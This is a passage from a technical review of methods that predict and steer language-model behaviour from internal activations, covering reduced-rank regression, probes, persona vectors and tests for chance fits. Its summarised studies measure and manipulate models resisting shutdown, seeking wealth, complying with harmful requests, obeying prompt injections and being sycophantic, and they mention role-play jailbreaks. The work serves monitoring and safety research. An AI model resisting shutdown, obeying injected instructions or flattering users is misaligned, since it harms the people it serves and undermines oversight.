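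The rank of RRR cannot exceed the number of outcomes, but there were hundreds of outcomes or more here, so this limit did not force the rank down to 20. However, neighbouring sites record similar signals, and each electrode supplied many outcomes, one for each time point around a word. Paris and Finn acknowledge that the recordings may be too coarse to support more components. The rank of 20 therefore describes what these activations share with these recordings, and finer recordings might reveal more components.

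To test whether the directions work for new people, they left out one participant at a time and chose the directions from everyone else's recordings. They then fitted only the weights from those directions to the left-out person's recordings. In all three data sets, tens of dimensions brought prediction close to its maximum. On the podcast and fMRI data, this took about as many dimensions as when the directions were chosen with the person's own recordings. The difference was larger for Cars 2, where only two other people were available. People in the same data set heard the same words, so the activations were the same and only the brain recordings differed.

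Transfer between data sets was weaker. Directions chosen on one data set did worse on a second than directions chosen on the second, but better than principal components transferred in the same way. Part of the loss may come from differences between the texts. PCA doesn't use the recordings, so its loss in transfer measures how much the activations differ between texts. Over 184 combinations of model, layer and pair of data sets, the loss for RRR had a correlation of 0.58 with the loss for PCA, so differences in the activations account for about a third of the variation in RRR's loss. That figure is uncertain because the same models and layers recur in every pair.

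Paris and Finn also tested which word properties they could decode from the directions. In all three data sets, a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to decode at low ranks from the RRR directions than from the same number of principal components. A word's concreteness was easier to decode from the RRR directions only with fMRI. Across all the properties, the advantages of RRR over principal components correlated at 0.70 between the two electrode data sets, but at about −0.1 between either of them and fMRI. The measurement method therefore seems to influence which directions RRR selects.

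Even the loudness of the speech was easier to decode from the RRR directions, although the models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn attribute this to linguistic features that tend to accompany loud speech. A direction chosen to predict sycophancy grades could similarly pick up a correlate of sycophancy.

### Predicting a reasoning model's later behaviour

A single response is a noisy measurement of a model's own behaviour, because replies vary between runs. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, dealt with this by estimating probabilities. They studied four reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For each model and behaviour, they proceeded as follows:

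1. Sample ten responses to each prompt and split them into sentences.
2. Cut each response off after every sentence in turn, and let the model complete it ten or more times.
3. Record the share of completions that show the behaviour. This is the estimated probability of the behaviour at that point in the response.

Three of the six behaviours came from two-option questions: preferring a smaller immediate reward, seeking wealth, and resisting shutdown. The other three came from free text: complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction planted in the input (prompt injection), and siding with a user whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong (sycophancy).

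Between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and behaviour, led to mixed outcomes over ten responses. Small differences in wording could greatly change the likely outcome. In one example, a response to a harmful request had a 70% chance of ending in compliance if it opened with "Okay", but 40% if it opened with "Alright".

The predictor was a linear probe on one layer's activation at the end of each sentence. Kortukov and colleagues trained it on 100 prompts per behaviour and tested it on 100 others. The average error was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the two-option questions and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for free text. In every setting, it was well below the error from guessing at random or always predicting the average. Some of this error comes from the labels, because an estimate from ten completions is off by 0.12 on average when the true probability is 0.5. Even a perfect probe would therefore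 appear to make errors.

Accuracy, measured as how often the probe and the label fell on the same side of 50%, ranged from 64% to 91% across the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. It was above 70% in 20 of them and highest on the refusal data. These figures depend on how common each behaviour is. Without intervention, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option only 7.7% of the time, so always guessing "unlikely" would probably score well above 70% too. The comparison of average errors is better evidence that the activations contain information about later behaviour.

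A second probe, trained only on activations from the final answers, was much worse at predicting later behaviour from early reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and closed in the final answer. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent behaviour already in the text differently from behaviour still to come. Another possible explanation is that the second probe had no training examples from the middle of the reasoning, where activations may differ from those in final answers for many reasons. Either way, a researcher who wants an early warning should train on activations from the point where the warning is needed.

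They then used the predictions to steer the model without editing its activations. The model writes ten candidates for its next sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scores each candidate, and the method keeps the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of responses with the behaviour under steering to reduce it, no steering, and steering to increase it.

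| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 5 / 46 / 89 | 4 / 26 / 77 | 10 / 24 / 60 | 3 / 18 / 69 |
| Wealth seeking | 15 / 43 / 81 | 5 / 13 / 39 | 6 / 8 / 25 | 4 / 13 / 32 |
| Resisting shutdown | 23 / 47 / 78 | 33 / 50 / 70 | 35 / 52 / 63 | 20 / 41 / 70 |
| Harmful compliance | 29 / 70 / 90 | 36 / 48 / 72 | 3 / 16 / 43 | 32 / 52 / 66 |
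| Prompt injection | 28 / 62 / 82 | 73 / 79 / 88 | 58 / 85 / 94 | 78 / 86 / 93 |
| Sycophancy | 14 / 70 / 94 | 33 / 70 / 88 | 43 / 59 / 87 | 40 / 66 / 88 |

The behaviour moved in the intended direction every time, though sometimes by only a few points. For the DeepSeek model, Kortukov and colleagues compared choosing sentences with adding a difference-in-means direction, at strengths that left fewer than 10% of answers in an unusable format. Choosing sentences had a stronger effect on three behaviours, a similar effect on one and a slightly weaker effect on two. It raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, in one of 12 settings, while adding the direction raised it in nine.

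Results for two of the other models were mixed. In gpt-oss-20b, the difference in means had a stronger effect on three behaviours but ruined almost all the output for the other three. In QwQ-32B, it usually had a stronger effect but failed completely on resisting shutdown. Choosing sentences also made some answers unusable: 18% when pushing gpt-oss-20b towards wealth seeking, and 15% when pushing the DeepSeek model towards sycophancy.

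The two methods use different information and intervene differently, so the comparison can't show that directions for predicting behaviour are better for steering. Text quality probably stays high mainly because the model writes every sentence without interference, but it has to write ten sentences for each one it keeps.

### Predictions from the prompt alone

Some properties of a response are predictable before the model has written a word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks on prompt activations from four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. They predicted six properties of the response:

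- its length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether the answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts

Predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values for the chat models and less strongly for the base models. Predictions of the other four properties were better than chance for both kinds of model. When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one data set and tested it on another, such as a different collection of maths problems, accuracy fell but stayed above the baseline.

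They also varied the width of the probe's hidden layer. A hidden layer with k units receives only k weighted sums of the activation, so its width limits the probe much as rank limits RRR, although the probe can combine the sums nonlinearly. Performance levelled off at a width of about 8 for correctness and factual agreement, 16 for length and number of steps, and 32 for the animal and the chosen option. A few directions therefore captured most of what these probes could predict.

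Dong and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models plan their responses, but the probes could instead be detecting features of the prompt. A hard question makes a wrong answer more likely, and a request for an essay makes a long response more likely, whether or not the model has planned anything. Prediction from the prompt would still be useful for monitoring. Prompting the models for the same predictions worked poorly. Base models' estimates of their own response length had almost no correlation with the actual length, and most chat models did only slightly better.

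Accuracy was also high at the start of a response, lower in the middle and higher again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then attends to local wording, and returns to the plan as the response develops. But they trained the probes on prompt activations and applied them unchanged to later positions. The dip may therefore have the same cause as the poor early predictions from Kortukov and colleagues' second probe, which was also applied at positions absent from its training data.

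### Shared structure across traits

Research on personality in language models offers some evidence that several behaviours share directions. However, researchers generally find these directions by comparing contrasting sets of text, rather than by fitting them to graded behaviour.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) studied the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they ran 5,000 texts labelled high and 5,000 labelled low through a model and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at each layer. They took a weighted average of these differences over the layers to get one vector per trait. When they applied PCA to the five vectors, the top three components explained between 93% and 96% of the variance in four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

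This is weaker evidence for a shared subspace than it may seem. Five vectors can vary in at most four dimensions around their mean, so even five perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 75%. The excess over 75% shows some overlap between the traits, but that overlap may come from the texts, for example if the high-extraversion and high-agreeableness texts are both cheerful.

The trait directions also worked for steering. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering towards the high and low ends of a trait gave average scores 2.64 points apart on a five-point scale. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about two points of its original 69%, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell by up to six points. But three components keep nearly all the variance among the five vectors, so projecting onto them barely changes most of the vectors. Successful steering is therefore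 stronger evidence for the trait directions than for the claim that they share a subspace.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) also starts from contrasts but keeps a separate direction for each trait. An automated pipeline takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and generates prompts that encourage or discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't. The main tests covered evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

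The researchers then tested whether the vectors predict behaviour. They wrote system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Activations before the response scored higher on the vector when the response went on to show the trait. The instructions caused much of the variation in behaviour, so the vector may partly have measured what the model had been told to do. Predicting sycophancy that no instruction had encouraged would be a harder test.

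The results on training data are less open to this objection. The researchers scored conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats, by how strongly they expected each one to increase a trait. Models trained on high-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after a language model had filtered out conversations that openly showed it. The scores therefore reflected something in the data that the filter missed. In another experiment, adding a persona vector during training reduced how much of the unwanted trait the model acquired. Anthropic suggests this is because the model no longer has to shift in that direction to fit the data. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the trait, but made the model less capable.

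Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, covered a much wider range of characters. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a swarm, and collected 1,200 responses per role. A grader sorted the responses by how fully the model had adopted the role. They then averaged the activations to get 377 to 463 role vectors per model. There were more vectors than roles because one role could supply two, one for full and one for partial role-play.

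PCA on these vectors needed between 4 and 19 components to explain 70% of their variance. The first component was very similar in all three models, with the roles' scores on it correlating above 0.92. It ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the model's default character, the helpful assistant, lay close to one end. PCA derived these components from variance, but the researchers had chosen the roles whose averages it analysed. In ordinary chats, the components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations.

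The Assistant Axis is a difference in means: the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over roles the model fully played. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means for other models because the first component may not always separate the assistant from other characters.

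They tested whether the axis predicted harmful behaviour, although it had not been fitted to do so. In each of 2,750 opening exchanges, the model answered a harmless question while playing a role. It then received one of 440 harmful questions. First answers that scored further from the assistant tended to be followed by more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation, and part of the rest depends on the role. An angel and a demon score about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

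The axis also showed that models can drift from their default assistant character without being told to. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away in emotional conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. A ridge regression on a numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply.

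Lu and colleagues then limited how far the activation h could drift:

h ← h − v · min(hᵀv − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, rescaled to length one, and τ is a lower limit. An activation with a score below τ moves up to τ, and all others stay the same. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks (prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. They chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on the same tests, so the effect on new attacks may be smaller.

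### Regressions fitted to behaviour scores

Few studies have fitted RRR, PLS or CCA directly to scores of a language model's own behaviour. None closely resembles the ten-behaviour example in the earlier sections, and the nearest cases use PLS with a single outcome.

In the closest example, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13B for numbers such as a person's year of birth or a town's population, then used PLS to predict the model's answer from its activation at the last token of the person's or town's name. The outcome was the model's answer, whether or not it was true, so the components targeted behaviour rather than facts about the world.

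One study fitted outcome-targeted components to language model activations for six numeric properties, using 1,000 people or places for each. R² was at least 0.79 for five of the properties but only 0.43 for elevation. For year of birth, seven of 5,120 possible components gave an R² of 0.91. Across the models tested, two to six components were generally enough to reach 95% of the best R². PCA needed more, and fits to shuffled answers found nothing predictive. Moving the activation along one component also changed the model's answer. For the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, different steps along the fifth component gave birth years from 1880 to 2012.

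These outcomes are much easier to measure than flattery because the answer is a number and needs no grader. Fitting PLS separately for each property also can't show whether several properties share components.

PLS has also worked with human grades, though the task was to judge conversations rather than predict a model's behaviour. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, used PLS to predict user satisfaction in 700 conversations that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The model processed each conversation once with a positive prompt added at the end and once with a negative one, and PLS took the difference between the two activations as input. With five components and Qwen3-14B, agreement with the experts was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.62 when the same model wrote out its rating.

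Replacing PLS with PCA lowered agreement from 0.80 to 0.55, which Sun and colleagues attribute to PCA's tendency to follow the topic of a conversation. With PLS, agreement also fell to 0.62 when they sampled the training data without giving extra weight to the rare conversations with extreme ratings, because the predictions then clustered around the middle of the scale. Behaviour grades that are mostly average could cause the same problem.

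Supervision doesn't always help this much. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), the first PLS component and the first PCA component each predicted almost perfectly the order in which entities, such as people or objects, appear in a text. PCA probably succeeds here because the order is a main source of variation in the activations studied.

Other studies use related methods for different purposes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) uses one-component PLS to predict a model's reasoning accuracy during training from changes in its weights rather than from its activations. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares how similar words are in a model's word-association responses with how similar the model's activations are for those words. In one of its two tasks, the match hardly changed when the researchers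 reduced the table of responses to a few dimensions with a method that, unlike RRR, does not use the activations.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses CCA to compare models on coordinates selected for their association with behaviour. The first canonical correlation was close to 1, but it was also high for coordinates chosen at random. The average of all the canonical correlations separated the two cases much better. For activations, it was 0.515 with the behaviour-related coordinates and 0.222 with the random ones.

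## How can a predictive component be told from a chance fit?

With more activation dimensions than responses, least squares fits even random grades exactly. With fewer dimensions, the fit is inexact but can still look good.

Regressing random grades for 200 responses on 50 activation dimensions gives an expected R² of about 0.25 on the training data, although the activations contain no information about the grades. After centring, the grades form a vector in a 199-dimensional space, and the regression's possible predictions form a 50-dimensional subspace. The vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average 50/199 of its squared length lies in that subspace. On new responses, the same weights do worse than guessing the average, with an R² of about −0.34 if the activations follow a normal distribution.

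This is overfitting to the sample. It gets worse when a method can also choose which blend of outcomes to predict.

### Chance correlations between two tables

Because CCA searches for the highest correlation, it also finds the activation direction and outcome blend that chance favours most. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give the size of the effect for two unrelated tables. Let a be the number of activation dimensions divided by the number of responses, and b the number of outcomes divided by the number of responses. If a + b is below 1, the largest squared canonical correlation in big samples is close to

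(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))².

With 50 dimensions, ten random outcomes and 200 responses, a is 0.25 and b is 0.05. The formula then gives a squared correlation of 0.46, or a correlation of 0.68. In tables this small, the typical correlation is slightly below that limit, and a correction that Bykhovskaya and Gorin also provide puts it nearer 0.66. With 2,000 responses, the limiting correlation drops to 0.23. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that in high dimensions, sizeable sample correlations don't imply that two data sets are related.

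These results assume normally distributed data, but Yang (2020) proved in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors* that the largest correlation behaves the same way under other distributions, as long as extreme values are rare enough. The assumption that responses are independent matters more in practice. Ten replies to one prompt contain less information than replies to ten prompts, so the formula underestimates how large a correlation chance can produce from them.

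*Rewriting or Reweighting?*, the August 2026 study in which randomly chosen coordinates gave high canonical correlations, uses a different kind of baseline. It examined whether 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families organise the same examples of sycophancy in similar ways. Hidden units in different models don't correspond to one another, so they can't be compared directly. For each model, a sparse classifier selected between 42 and 101 units associated with sycophancy, and PCA reduced these to the components that held 90% of their variance. CCA then compared each pair of models on the same examples.

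As a control, the researchers repeated the comparison with the same number of randomly chosen units, using both the units' activations and their contributions to their layer's output. The table gives averages over all pairs of models.

| | Activations, selected units | Activations, random units | Contributions, selected units | Contributions, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top correlation | 0.938 | 0.667 | 0.974 | 0.817 |
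| Mean of all correlations | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.648 | 0.233 |

A top correlation of 0.974 is less convincing when compared with 0.817. The mean is more informative, because one favourable pair can't make it high on its own.

The study partly attributes the high random values to CCA's search for the best combination, but sampling noise can explain only a small part of them. If the comparison used all 6,678 examples in the study's sycophancy data, the formula gives at most 0.24 for two unrelated sets of 101 units. Random units in different models must therefore share real information about the examples, perhaps their topic or length. So the control mainly tests whether the alignment is specific to sycophancy.

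Some of the alignment between the selected units also comes from the selection itself, because the classifiers chose units in every model to separate the same labels. A comparison with random units doesn't measure how much. The study describes a further control that repeats the selection with shuffled labels, which tests more directly what selection can produce by chance.

### Does a rank limit protect against overfitting?

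A rank limit gives a regression fewer weights to fit noise with. The table shows how much this helps on the training data in the example with 50 dimensions, 200 responses and ten random outcomes. The last column gives the R² for predicting a single grade in the first and last rows, and for predicting the component's own blend of grades in the middle row.

| Fit | Share of all outcome variance explained | R² for its own target |
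|---|---|---|
| One direction fixed in advance | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Best single RRR component | about 5% | about 0.38 |
| Ten separate regressions | 25% | 0.25 |

Limiting the model to one component reduces the share of total variance it explains by fitting noise to nearly 5%, about a fifth of the unrestricted regression's share. A rank-one model has 59 free parameters, against 500 for the separate regressions, and would explain only 3% if each parameter fitted as much noise as an ordinary regression weight. It explains more because RRR searches all weighted combinations of the ten grades for the one that the activations happen to fit best.

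The last column shows how much that search inflates R². The leading component predicts its own blend with an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.25 for a single random grade. A researcher who reports only this R² would therefore get a better result from noise with RRR than with an ordinary regression. CCA, which maximises this quantity, reaches about 0.43.

The limit protects even less against chance fits when dimensions outnumber responses, because a rank-one fit without a penalty then predicts its blend perfectly. A ridge penalty protects more in this case. In simulations by Wu and Pillow, it reduced the error most when samples were few.

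Reporting the best of several layers widens the search further. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers on a test set of 50 refusals and 50 other replies, and no layer contains any information about refusal. The AUROC at each layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would average 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but trying several token positions, graders and sets of behaviours adds to it.

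### Holding out prompt families

Data held out by row can still be too similar to the training data. Suppose the 500 responses consist of ten replies to each of 50 prompts, and 60% of the variance in the flattery grade lies between prompts. If the researcher assigns rows to folds at random, almost every prompt appears in both the training and test data. A regression could then reach an R² of about 0.55 just by identifying each prompt and predicting the average grade of its eight training replies, without learning anything about flattery that applies to new prompts.

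Holding out whole prompt families for testing prevents a component from scoring well just by recognising prompts. A family contains all replies to a prompt, together with its paraphrases and any other prompts built from the same template or source question. Kortukov and colleagues did something similar when they trained their probes on 100 prompts per behaviour and tested them on 100 others.

Splitting by family makes the estimate noisier, because there are 50 independent units instead of 500, and error bars should reflect the smaller number. Deciding what counts as a family also takes judgement. Ten scenarios in which a user shows off a poem may be one family or ten, depending on how widely the researcher wants the result to apply. A split within one data set does not show whether the component would work on new kinds of data.

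### Circular analysis and nested cross-validation

Held-out data no longer provide an independent test if they influenced an earlier step of the analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues described this mistake in neuroscience in 2009 and called it circular analysis, or double dipping. A typical case is selecting brain areas because they respond strongly to a stimulus, then using the same recordings to measure how strongly they respond.

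It is easy to make the equivalent mistake with RRR by choosing a component from all 200 responses, computing its scores, and cross-validating only the small regression that predicts the blend from the scores. The direction and the blend then already depend on every test response. In the noise example, cross-validation would give an R² close to 0.38, although the component predicts nothing on new responses. Selecting hidden units, removing badly predicted outcomes and choosing components all have to happen inside each training fold.

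Selection is less of a problem when it doesn't depend on the relationship being tested. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* kept the 10% of brain-scan voxels (small volumes of tissue) with the most reliable responses. This criterion did not use language model activations, so it could not favour voxels that matched them by chance. However, the paper reports that a ridge penalty of 0.2 was best across its five cross-validation folds, and it appears to use the same folds for the final scores. The resulting bias is probably small because all fits use one penalty.

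The bias can be larger when a researcher tunes layer, rank and penalty together. With 32 layers, ten ranks and ten penalties there are 3,200 combinations, and the highest cross-validated score among them is likely to be too optimistic. Nested cross-validation separates the tuning from the scoring:

1. Divide the prompt families into five groups and set one aside.
2. Run cross-validation within the other four groups for every combination of layer, rank and penalty, and pick the best.
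3. Refit with that combination on all four groups and score the result on the group set aside.
4. Repeat until each group has served as the test set once, and average the five scores.

With five inner folds as well, this takes 8,000 ridge fits, since one fit supplies the components for all ten ranks. The five rounds may choose different layers or ranks, so the average score estimates how well the whole procedure works rather than how well any single component predicts. Large disagreement between the rounds means the data don't determine which layer or rank is best. If responses are plentiful, one untouched test set can replace the five rounds and requires less computing.

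### Shuffled outcomes

Even a clean held-out score can be above zero by luck, particularly with few prompt families. A permutation test estimates how often luck alone would produce a score at least as high as the real one. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each response receives another response's grades, and reruns the entire procedure, including the tuning. Moving whole rows preserves the correlations between the ten grades. If 4 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

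The shuffle test also works for statistics computed without held-out data, such as the top canonical correlation, because the shuffled runs overfit in the same way as the real one. It can be used without a formula for what noise would produce. A test of this kind removed most of the false components in Celotto and colleagues' simulations.

The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. If ten replies to the same prompt tend to get similar grades, shuffling individual rows destroys that similarity and makes the shuffled scores too low. The researcher can instead swap whole sets of grades between prompts. Paris and Finn's time-shifted copies similarly preserved the slow drift of brain recordings.

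A result that passes the test shows that the activations and grades are related, but the relation may be uninteresting, for example if both depend on the topic. To rule out topic as an explanation, a researcher can shuffle grades only among responses on the same topic. The shuffled data keep the differences between topics, so the real score has to exceed what the regression can achieve from those differences alone.

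### Control tasks and selectivity

To test whether a probe that labels nouns and verbs reads grammar from a network's activations or just memorises which words are nouns, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task in held-out text only by recognising words it saw in training and recalling their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

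They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives percentages.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes were almost equally accurate on the real task but differed widely in how much they could memorise. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real task and by 7 points on the control task. The rank limit therefore reduced memorising, but the restricted probe still recalled random labels for most words.

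Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it more.

For behaviour grades, the control uses prompts in place of words. The researcher gives each prompt a random grade, assigns it to all replies to that prompt, and refits the regression. If rows are split at random, a high control score shows how much the regression gains by recognising prompts. If the data are split by prompt family, the control score should fall to chance, so a higher score suggests that near-duplicates have leaked between folds.

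Barez and colleagues describe control tasks more loosely, as random labels for the inputs. If each input gets its own random label, memorising those labels doesn't help on new inputs. Selectivity on held-out data is then the margin over chance, and it can't detect the memorising that worried Hewitt and Liang.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself for the labels. It scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels is due to the probe alone, because the activations also determine how easily it can tell words apart. Selectivity is therefore best treated as a property of the probe and the activations together.

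For graded outcomes, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference in accuracy with a ratio. It shuffles the outcomes ten times, averages the error of the resulting probes, and reports one minus the ratio of the real probe's error to that average. This score is easy to read but can overstate how well a weak probe predicts. In the first noise example, the shuffled fit has a held-out R² of −0.34, so its squared error is 1.34 times that of always guessing the mean outcome. A real probe that only matched the mean guess would score 1 − 1/1.34, or about 0.25, even though its held-out R² would be zero.

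*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a control task and restricted shuffling to test probes trained on activations from a chain of reasoning. The probes predicted whether patching an activation, which means copying it from one run of a model into another, would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control task gave all activations at a position the same random label. Restricted shuffling kept each position's success rate by shuffling the real labels only among activations at the same position, separately in each fold. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

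### Random directions and other networks

Shuffling changes the outcomes and keeps the activations fixed. A researcher can also keep the outcomes and replace the fitted direction with a random one, to test whether almost any direction would have predicted the behaviour. Many did in Hsu and colleagues' study, where random directions did nearly as well as fitted ones at the best layer.

Comparing a fitted component with random directions is only fair on held-out data. In the noise example, the best RRR component explains about 5% of the outcome variance in the training data, while a direction fixed in advance explains 0.5%, although neither has any predictive value. This advantage disappears on held-out data. If the researcher picks the component's layer by its score, they should pick layers for the random directions in the same way and from the same set.

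Replacing the whole network tests whether the result depends on what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into an untrained network, and a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as well as on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* used models trained on proteins instead of text, with similar architectures and the same training objective as some of its language models. The match with brain activity disappeared, which makes it unlikely that just any large transformer would have produced the correlations.

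### Stability across resamples

A component can predict well on held-out data and still point in a different direction each time someone collects a new sample. This matters little for a monitor but a great deal for anyone who wants to interpret the component. The usual check is to refit on different subsets of the prompt families and compare the subspaces. If U₁ and U₂ each contain r perpendicular directions of length one, their overlap is

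‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/r,

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* uses this measure to follow a model's behaviour-related subspace through further training. Its average overlap with the original subspace was 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.939 after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The natural yardstick for such numbers is the overlap between two fits to the same model on different samples.

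Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an expected overlap (squared cosine similarity) of 1/4,096, but that is too low a baseline for resampled fits. The bootstrap, a common resampling method, draws 500 responses with replacement, so any two resamples share many responses. With random grades, a heavy ridge penalty and activations that vary equally in all directions, the fitted directions from two resamples have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, an overlap of 0.25. The directions are similar because both fits have overfitted some of the same responses. Splitting the families into two halves avoids this, but leaves less data for each fit.

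Directions fitted on separate halves of the data can agree for reasons unrelated to the grades. A heavy penalty favours high-variance directions, which may be stable whatever the grades are. Repeating the split-half comparison with shuffled grades shows how much agreement comes from the activations alone.

A repeatable component can also have low overlap between samples. Suppose two activation dimensions have a correlation of 0.99. A fit to one sample may put all the weight on the first dimension, and a fit to another sample may put it all on the second. The two directions are perpendicular, so their overlap is zero, yet their scores on new responses are nearly the same. Researchers should therefore compare the scores as well as the directions. If the scores agree but the directions don't, the component is a repeatable measurement whose individual weights can't be reliably interpreted.

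## Does a component track the behaviour or only the way it was measured?

A component can pass every test in the previous section and still not track the behaviour it is named after. Nested cross-validation on new prompt families shows that the component predicts the grades, but the held-out responses have the same grader, prompt style and list of scored behaviours as the training responses. If the grader gives longer replies higher marks for flattery, a component that tracks length will predict those marks on new prompts too.

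A component may track only the way a behaviour was measured, a problem that can be called measurement overfitting. More data of the same kind will not remove this problem, because the component reflects a real, repeatable pattern in the data rather than a chance fit.

### The choice of outcomes

In the earlier example with three activation dimensions, RRR's first component was x2 because two flattery grades, y1 and y2, depended on it. If the researcher drops y2, the predictable variance along x2 falls from 8 to 4, while the predictable variance in the hedging grade, y3, stays at 5. The first component then becomes (0.1, 0, 2), the direction that predicts y3, even though the model and its activations haven't changed.

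With two components, RRR finds the same plane from either list, so the choice of list matters most when a researcher keeps very few components or interprets the first one. A researcher who claims to have found "the main axis of the model's behaviour" has found the main axis of one list of outcomes. If that list comes from existing benchmarks, the first component will be weighted toward whatever benchmark builders have measured most often. CCA is less sensitive to duplicates, but it too can only find components for outcomes on the list.

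A simple check is to drop each column in turn and report how far the components move.

### Ten traits and one judge

A shared grader can cause a worse problem. Suppose a language model grades ten unrelated traits, each with a predictable variance of 1, and adds 0.5 times the length of the reply to every score. Length has a variance of 1, is unrelated to the traits, and is easy to predict from the activations.

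Each fitted grade then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and any two fitted grades have a covariance of 0.25. Their covariance matrix is

I + 0.25 × **11**ᵀ,

where **1** is a column of ten ones. The top eigenvector gives all ten grades equal weight, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5. The other nine eigenvalues are 1. Of the 3.5 units of variance in the first component, 2.5 come from length and 1 from the traits. Length supplies only 20% of the predictable variance of any single grade, but 71% of the variance of the first component.

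A researcher who sees a component that raises all ten grades might take it for a general disposition. If each grade also contains independent noise of variance 1, the component predicts its own blend of grades on new responses with an R² of 3.5/4.5, or 0.78, and would easily pass a shuffle test. Standardising the grades doesn't change this, because they already have equal variances. CCA also ranks this component first. Full-covariance RRR doesn't help either, because it adjusts for errors that the activations can't predict.

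Grading more traits makes the problem worse. Length accounts for 43% of the first component's variance with three traits, 71% with ten and 91% with forty.

But adding outcomes can also help a lot, as it did when y1 and y2 measured the same flattery. The table compares four cases with ten grades. In each case, a judge's bias adds 0.25 to the predictable variance of every grade. A "separate" bias means each judge responds to a different irrelevant property, such as length, formatting or headings.

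| What the grades measure | Judges' bias | Variance of first component | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated traits | the same | 3.5 | 71% |
| Ten unrelated traits | separate | 1.25 | 20% |
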